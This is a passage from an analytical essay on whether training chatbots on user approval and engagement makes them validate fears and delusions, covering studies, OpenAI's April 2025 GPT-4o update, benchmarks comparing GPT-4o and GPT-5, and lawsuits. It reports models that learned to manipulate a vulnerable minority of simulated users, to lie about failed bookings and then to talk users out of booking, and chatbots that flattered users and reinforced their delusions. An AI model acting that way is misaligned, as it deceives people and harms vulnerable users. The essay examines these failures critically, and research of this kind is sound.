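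The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user had apparently come to believe something false. The share was well below average when users had sent messages that the chatbot wrote for them and then regretted it. Ratings seem to reflect the harm that users notice, and someone who has adopted a false belief doesn't notice the harm.

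Each rating covers a whole conversation, so these ratings can't show how the same users would have rated a calmer reply. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. More importantly for the question of fear, the category includes users who were told by the chatbot that they were prophets or divine beings. Those users may have been delighted, and the study does not report separate ratings for users who felt persecuted.

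A thumbs-up also has no effect on a model unless a developer trains on it. The study tested a preference model of the kind that Anthropic uses in training, on 360 invented prompts chosen to invite harmful agreement and similar failings. Selecting the replies that the preference model scored highest did not much change how often these failings occurred. The developer's reward therefore differed from users' thumbs ratings, which is possible because the developer had also trained the preference model to favor honesty and harmlessness. But developers sometimes include users' ratings in the reward, as OpenAI did for a 2025 update to GPT-4o.

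In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a model directly on such ratings. They started with a safety-trained Llama model and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. In each round, they trained the model towards the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and away from the worst-rated sixteenth. In one setting, users described a problem such as gambling or drinking, and gave high ratings if the model supported the habit. Within a few rounds, the model had learned to encourage such habits.

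The researchers then made only 2% of the users respond well to such encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from notes about their personality, and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. It could still do this when the notes did not describe the users as gullible. In the formula, the reward depends on the context as well as the reply, so training can make bad replies more likely for one kind of user without changing how the model treats the rest.

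An average over all users would hardly reveal this. If harmful agreement rose from 5% to 28% for 2% of users and stayed at 5% for the others, the overall rate would rise only to 5.5%. The trained models scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in another, a model that had learned to lie about failed bookings learned a subtler tactic instead, talking users out of booking.

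A frightened message would be an easy cue for a model to learn, since anyone who writes about signals from a porch light has revealed more than the notes did. But none of the experiments involved fear or paranoia, and no real people gave ratings. The researchers also designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments show what training on such users does to a model, but not how common such users are. Williams and colleagues reply that even a small minority would be enough to have this effect. That is right, but we still don't know whether people who fear their neighbours belong to that minority.

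### What keeps people talking and what brings them back

Chai Research, which runs an app where people talk to fictional characters, tested engagement rewards on its own users. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) further trained GPT-J, a small open model, on novels because they had found that training it on ordinary conversations made it bland. For each message, the chatbot generated four replies. A second model predicted how users would respond to each one, and the chatbot showed the user the reply with the highest predicted score.

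This changes what users see without changing the chatbot itself. If 5% of the possible replies fed a fear and the second model always ranked those highest, users would see one 19% of the time when the second model chose from four replies, and 56% of the time when it chose from sixteen. As with the formula, the method can only select replies the chatbot could already write, and training on novels gave the chatbot more dramatic options.

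In the main experiment, Chai divided new users into groups and followed them for thirty days. The table shows the results relative to those of a group whose chatbot had no second model.

| The second model predicted that the user would | Average conversation length | Users who returned on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

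The percentages are relative, so a rise of 30.3% could mean that 13 users in a hundred came back instead of 10. Predicting whether users would keep talking had the largest effect on conversation length and the smallest on return visits. Time spent and return visits are evidently different goals, although people often call both "engagement". A worried user who is kept talking until four in the morning might be less likely to come back than one who got a satisfying answer at two.

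Selecting replies that were likely to receive the top star rating lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which could easily be chance. That may be because 84% of rated replies received the top rating, so the ratings carried little information.

The experiment assigned real users to different systems, so it is strong evidence that a company can raise engagement by selecting replies. Irvine and colleagues did not examine what the selected replies said, so the experiment provides no evidence about fear. The replies could have been more alarming, more romantic or just more coherent. Coherence is a serious possibility because GPT-J is a weak model, and a better chatbot would gain less from being made more coherent.

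*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* did examine the content of replies, in experiments about personal conflicts. People given sycophantic advice rated it higher, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to return than people given other advice. They were also less willing to repair the conflict. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and gave less attention to that person's point of view. A chatbot that did this in the neighbours case would leave out innocent reasons someone might look out of a window. But the experiments did not test whether people actually returned. The findings also may not apply to replies that confirm a fear, because the sycophantic replies told people they were in the right, which is more pleasant to hear than that they are in danger.

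### Do the lessons of social media apply?

The engagement account is appealing largely because emotional content seems to spread well on news sites and social media, as in the research that Ghafouri and Ferrara cite. If an audience that rewards alarm has made human writers more alarming, it might do the same to a model.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested something close to this. They trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between two versions of each text, and the models trained on the preferred one. In one method, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version. GPT-4o checked the texts for several kinds of harmful content, and most kinds became more common after training, even though the models had instructions to be truthful.

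The table shows the results of the method that included the audience's thoughts.

| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populist rhetoric in election statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in election statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The most striking result the paper reports is a 188.6% increase in Qwen's social media disinformation, but that is only about 3 more posts in a hundred, and Llama's disinformation fell on the same task. Populist rhetoric is more closely related to fear. One candidate began as a "defender of our Constitution" and ended up opposing "the radical progressive left's assault" on it, so the training had added an enemy. But most of the populism was there before training. About a quarter of the statements were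 already populist, and the amplification ratios against the starting models are only 1.12 and 1.08.

The audience was also a language model. The one check with real people covered only sales pitches, and they preferred the trained Llama's version 56% of the time.

These results apply most directly when a company uses a model to write posts or headlines, since that text competes for attention just as a human writer's would. Private conversations differ in ways that could weaken the effect. An alarming headline can attract someone who was looking for the football scores, but a chatbot user has already chosen the subject. People who share a frightening story may want to warn friends or show whose side they are on, and neither motive applies when nobody else is reading. News stories also usually describe dangers to other people, and many readers who enjoy a story about a stalker would close an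 app that told them they were being stalked.

Chatbots could also be worse than a news feed because they can be lurid only with the people who respond to it. A newspaper prints the same front page for everyone, so it will lose some subscribers if it is too lurid. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the models learned to single out the vulnerable 2% in this way. Training for engagement could therefore produce chatbots that are calm with most people and frightening with a few, rather than the visible, general rise in alarm that experience with social media might lead us to look for.

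### Fear is not flattery

These studies measured agreement, falsehood, harmful advice, populism and time spent, but not whether rewards make a chatbot feed people's fears more often. The conversations about persecution on Claude.ai came closest, but they had no separate ratings, so they can't show that frightened users reward a chatbot for confirming a fear. There is even less evidence here that people reward emotional intensity, because no study rated replies for intensity and then checked which ones people preferred. Distress-like output, such as Gemma's expressions of despair over puzzles, is even further from anything rewarded in these studies.

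Findings about flattery may not carry over to fear. Users may approve of a response because it agrees with them or because it makes them feel good. Flattery does both, but agreeing with a user's fear can make them feel worse. A user who suspects the neighbours and asks "am I crazy?" may be so relieved to be believed that the bad news hardly matters. A user who asks about a lump probably hopes to hear that it is harmless, and may reward a chatbot for saying so when it shouldn't. Training for approval could therefore make the same model too likely to confirm suspicions about neighbours and to dismiss worries about lumps.

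Companies already have the data for a first test. In conversations about being watched, they could compare how users rate replies that confirm the fear and replies that are calmer, separately for users who were convinced from the start and users who were only wondering. Any difference in ratings may arise because different kinds of people received the two kinds of reply. An experiment could settle that, but no company should assign users to a chatbot that feeds their paranoia. A company could ethically give some users a version trained to be calmer about such suspicions and check whether they rate it lower or come back less often.

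## Did the pursuit of returning users cause ChatGPT's validation of delusions in 2025?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged some of their worst ideas. The company then publicly explained how it had trained, tested and approved the update, so outsiders know more about it than about most changes to a chatbot. People often conclude that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions because OpenAI wanted them to keep coming back. That conclusion combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other: that the pursuit of returning users made the chatbot more validating, and that its validation made people ill or made an illness worse.

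### The April update

OpenAI gave its account in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, on 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The fullest outside account is a *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

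The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Its changes included fresher data, better use of what the chatbot remembered about a user, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and has not published an experiment that removes one change at a time.

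A small shift in the weights can reverse what training favours. Suppose the total reward is:

*reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × thumbs signal*

Suppose also that a reply treating the neighbours' porch light as a secret message scores 1 point worse than a calm reply on the main signal and 2 points better on the thumbs signal. If *w* is 0.2, the suspicious reply scores 0.4 points lower overall, and training makes it rarer. If *w* is 0.4, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training makes it more common, even if nobody at the company wants a more paranoid chatbot.

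According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its posts, OpenAI doesn't mention return visits in this test, but it says that its A/B tests generally look at ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns", and that the users who tried the update seemed to like it.

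The two accounts differ over how clear the warnings were. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI writes that some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI released HH after a specific warning about its sycophancy. The company agrees that it put users' positive reactions ahead of its testers' unease, which it calls "the wrong call". It also had no test for sycophancy that an update had to pass before release.

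The release began on 24 April, reached everyone the next day, and drew complaints at once. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking their truth. OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

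Research on approval rewards had mostly measured flattery and agreement, which left open whether such rewards also feed fear. OpenAI's list of the update's effects is some evidence that they can, since it includes "validating doubts, fueling anger" and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI gives no figures or examples, so we can't tell how often the doubts were about being watched rather than about a job or a marriage.

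### Reward in training, or choice at release?

OpenAI could have pursued returning users during training, by rewarding the model for replies that brought people back. Or it could have trained several versions with other goals and then released the one that users returned to most often.

There is no good evidence that the pursuit of returning users caused ChatGPT to validate delusions in 2025. The new reward came from users' thumbs ratings, not from return visits. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed the weight given to exchanges that users liked. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises their article as showing that OpenAI optimised the chatbot specifically to raise interaction rates. The article doesn't go that far, although it describes the company as turning a dial that increased usage, which could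 suggest that reading. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back "presented risks". But the article quotes her about an earlier dispute over Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's technology, so her remark isn't evidence of how the company trained GPT-4o.

There is better evidence that return visits influenced OpenAI's decision to release HH. It includes the four employees' account of HH and an on-the-record statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that OpenAI began tracking in early 2023 how often people used the chatbot. By April 2025, according to the article, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure. But users also preferred HH's replies in comparisons with others, so OpenAI might have chosen HH without any figures on return visits.

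Choosing between finished versions also has a limited effect. Suppose five candidates feed a user's paranoia in 4%, 5%, 5%, 6% and 8% of replies to messages like the one about the neighbours. Choosing the 8% candidate gives a rate 1.4 times the average, and no choice among the five could give a higher one. Repeated choices could do more. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and if each had multiplied the rate by 1.3, it would have risen to 3.7 times its original level. That assumes each version kept the previous one's tendencies, which is uncertain because every update involved new post-training.

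Most likely, then, training on approval made HH sycophantic, and OpenAI released it because test users liked it and came back to it.

OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and proposed to fix this by giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help with users who enjoy flattery at first but later regret it. However, it could make things worse for someone in a delusional spiral, who may return every day for weeks and so appear very satisfied. Longreads quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky making the same point, that a person slowly going insane "looks like an additional monthly user" to a corporation.

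### Disturbing conversations before and after HH

HH was the default for only a few days, and many of the known cases began earlier or later. In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no one else had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, confirmed this to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In May, after the rollback, Allan Brooks spent his 21 days on the formula that could supposedly take down the internet. The reward that OpenAI blamed for HH can't have caused the experiences described in the March emails or Brooks's delusion.

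The reporters found that OpenAI rolled back to GG, a version from late March, because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. But Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. So the sycophancy had a cause that predated the April reward.

That cause may still have been approval. OpenAI wrote, as if this were routine, that it teaches its models partly through signals such as thumbs ratings, but it later wrote that the April update added a reward based on them. The company has not explained how earlier versions used the ratings. They may have had a smaller influence on GG, or GG's sycophancy may have come mainly from paid raters or from the models' tendency to continue a conversation in the spirit in which it began.

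Some earlier episodes are harder to attribute to users' approval. In 2023, when Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine, the chatbot made threats in long conversations and told a *Times* columnist that it loved him. Users are unlikely to have rewarded threats. Krueger tested OpenAI's technology in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and found that it sometimes answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with disturbing, detailed guidance. Language models could evidently respond badly to vulnerable people before OpenAI had figures on returning users to pursue. OpenAI's later decisions could still have contributed, because a badly chosen reward can strengthen a bad tendency that a model already has.

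A case from April 2026 also suggests that seeking users' approval only partly explains why ChatGPT validated delusions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces part of a complaint by a woman whose former partner stalked her. He believed he had found a cure for sleep apnea. She alleges that GPT-4o told him his work threatened a trillion-dollar industry, convinced him that powerful people were after him, and claimed that helicopters were monitoring him. Flattery explains the praise for the cure, but the claim about helicopters fits better with the idea that a chatbot continues such a conversation as a thriller. The complaint is one side's summary, and the man may have brought up his pursuers first.

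### GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the same conversations

If OpenAI's decisions influenced how much its chatbot validated delusions, a model trained with different priorities should behave differently. Kirgis and colleagues compared GPT-4o with GPT-5, which replaced it as the default in August 2025. They tested each model in ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface and through the API, which software developers use. They ran each of the four combinations through the same 14 scenarios, each lasting 20 turns. Five scenarios involved conspiracies, five involved mania or psychosis, and the rest covered subjects such as AI consciousness.

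Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user, with instructions to follow the chatbot into delusional thinking but not to introduce such thinking itself. Two research assistants marked good and bad behaviour in every reply and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. A reply could contain several instances, and the table shows the average total rating per reply.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, chat | GPT-4o, API | GPT-5, chat | GPT-5, API |
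|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing a delusion | 3.57 | 6.59 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Escalating the story or emotion | 1.73 | 3.01 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Sycophancy | 1.66 | 1.98 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Pushing back | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 1.50 |

In the chat interface, GPT-4o scored more than three times as high as GPT-5 for reinforcing delusions and about six times as high for escalation. The difference in delusion reinforcement is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 14 conversations per column. GPT-5 still flattered the user more than it pushed back.

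Kirgis and colleagues conclude that companies' policy choices influence these behaviours. That seems right, but it doesn't identify which choice made GPT-4o so validating. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, and training against a behaviour can reduce it whatever its cause. The researchers also ran their API tests in October 2025, long after OpenAI withdrew HH.

GPT-4o's total for bad behaviour was 12.70 through the API and 7.40 in the chat interface, although OpenAI presents the API versions as the models that ChatGPT uses. If the underlying model was the same, the difference can't come from training, but it could come from hidden instructions, safety filters or a system that passes sensitive conversations to another model. OpenAI had announced such a system by then, so the chat scores may understate how badly GPT-4o behaved with users in the spring.

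Those safeguards may have worked better for signs of mental illness than for suspicion of conspiracies. In the chat interface, GPT-4o's good behaviour outweighed its bad behaviour in three of the five scenarios about mania or psychosis, but in none of the five about conspiracies. In one conversation about vaccines, after discussion of cold storage and tracking labels, GPT-4o offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampering with vials, followed by a fake official denial. Someone who is suspicious but shows no obvious sign of illness might never trigger a filter designed to detect psychosis.

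A model's behaviour can also change greatly while its name stays the same. In August 2025, an earlier benchmark had recorded about ten times as much bad behaviour as good from GPT-5 through the API. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. OpenAI had been retraining GPT-5 to handle distress, and the company's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a similarly large change. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% for the previous GPT-5 to 92% for the new one. OpenAI wrote both the standard and the test, and chose conversations likely to go wrong, so neither figure describes ordinary use. But if OpenAI could change the behaviour this much within months, it lasted for most of 2025 partly because the company did not make fixing it a higher priority.

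### Would these people have fallen ill anyway?

OpenAI also estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The newsletter Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, this amounts to 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. The Decoder reports a total of about three million, but this counts some people more than once because the groups overlap.

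Small errors could distort these estimates because the signs are so rare. OpenAI warns that its detection system has to accept some false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,500, or 0.04%, more than half of the 0.07% would be mistakes. It could also miss people who hide their symptoms. More importantly, the figures count users in distress whether or not ChatGPT made them worse. OpenAI published no matching estimate for the months before the update, so nobody can tell from these figures whether psychosis became more common.

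Some users would have become psychotic in 2025 whatever chatbot they used. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 5,000 has a first psychotic episode each year. Among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week that April, about 100,000 would have one within a year, or roughly 1,900 a week. Many would talk to ChatGPT about it, as they did about other things. The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died (Hill and Valentino-DeVries). Coincidence alone could produce far more than 50 cases, and reporters look for the most striking ones.

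People often reply that some of these users had no history of mental illness. According to Eugene Torres and his mother, he had no history of mental illness that might cause breaks with reality before he came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody has a history of psychosis before their first psychotic episode.

A chatbot can harm someone who is already ill or would have become ill anyway. A friend who tells a frightened man that his mother is spying on him harms him even if his illness began years earlier. *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* (Berg, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions. Experts told the *Times* that studies suggest 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. If 50 million users were prone to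 it and validation raised their yearly risk of a crisis by one in 10,000, there would be 5,000 more crises a year, too few to stand out if 100,000 occurred anyway.

The coincidence objection also doesn't affect the first half of the argument, that ChatGPT validated what people believed, because it concerns only whether they would have fallen ill anyway. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, the user was a language model, which can't fall ill, and GPT-4o still reinforced the delusions the user expressed.

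Studies of ordinary users don't settle the matter either. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may have used it more. The A/B test of HH is more informative if OpenAI assigned users to versions at random, as companies usually do. If 100,000 users had HH for two weeks, we would expect fewer than one first psychotic episode at the rate above, too few to detect even a doubling. But about 70 of them (0.07%) would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in any week, and a doubling of that number would be easy to see.

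### The position in late 2026

Several groups of plaintiffs are now arguing versions of the engagement account in court. In February 2026, a California judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs and endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In October, eight state attorneys general also sued. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users and raise engagement.

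The case closest to the neighbours message is that of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge allowed the estate's lawsuit to continue alongside a separate one on behalf of his mother's estate. The judge considered whether the two lawsuits duplicated each other and did not decide whether ChatGPT caused the deaths.

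OpenAI disputes that it is to blame. After the suicide of the teenager Adam Raine, it argued that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In November 2026, it asked a judge to dismiss 41 lawsuits over a school shooting in Canada, arguing in part that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, as Infobae's *OpenAI pidió un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026) reports. If more courts accepted that argument, it could weaken claims that ChatGPT is a defective product, but it would not explain why ChatGPT validated delusions. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible.

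The lawsuits might produce documents that help answer this question. Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 who had approved the April update, which measures the company used and what score a version needed for release. Figures for the other candidate versions would be especially useful. If a less sycophantic version matched HH on everything except return visits, the company chose HH to get more returning users.

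OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers in August 2025, after many complained that GPT-5 was cold, and removed it from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Outside researchers therefore can't repeat the comparison in the chat interface.

OpenAI still measures return visits. In November 2025, it described its aim to the *Times* as "healthy engagement", and a spokesperson said that it pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. It has also promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good, and has added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests. These commitments may conflict with its commercial goals. In October 2025, according to four employees, Turley told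 staff that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.
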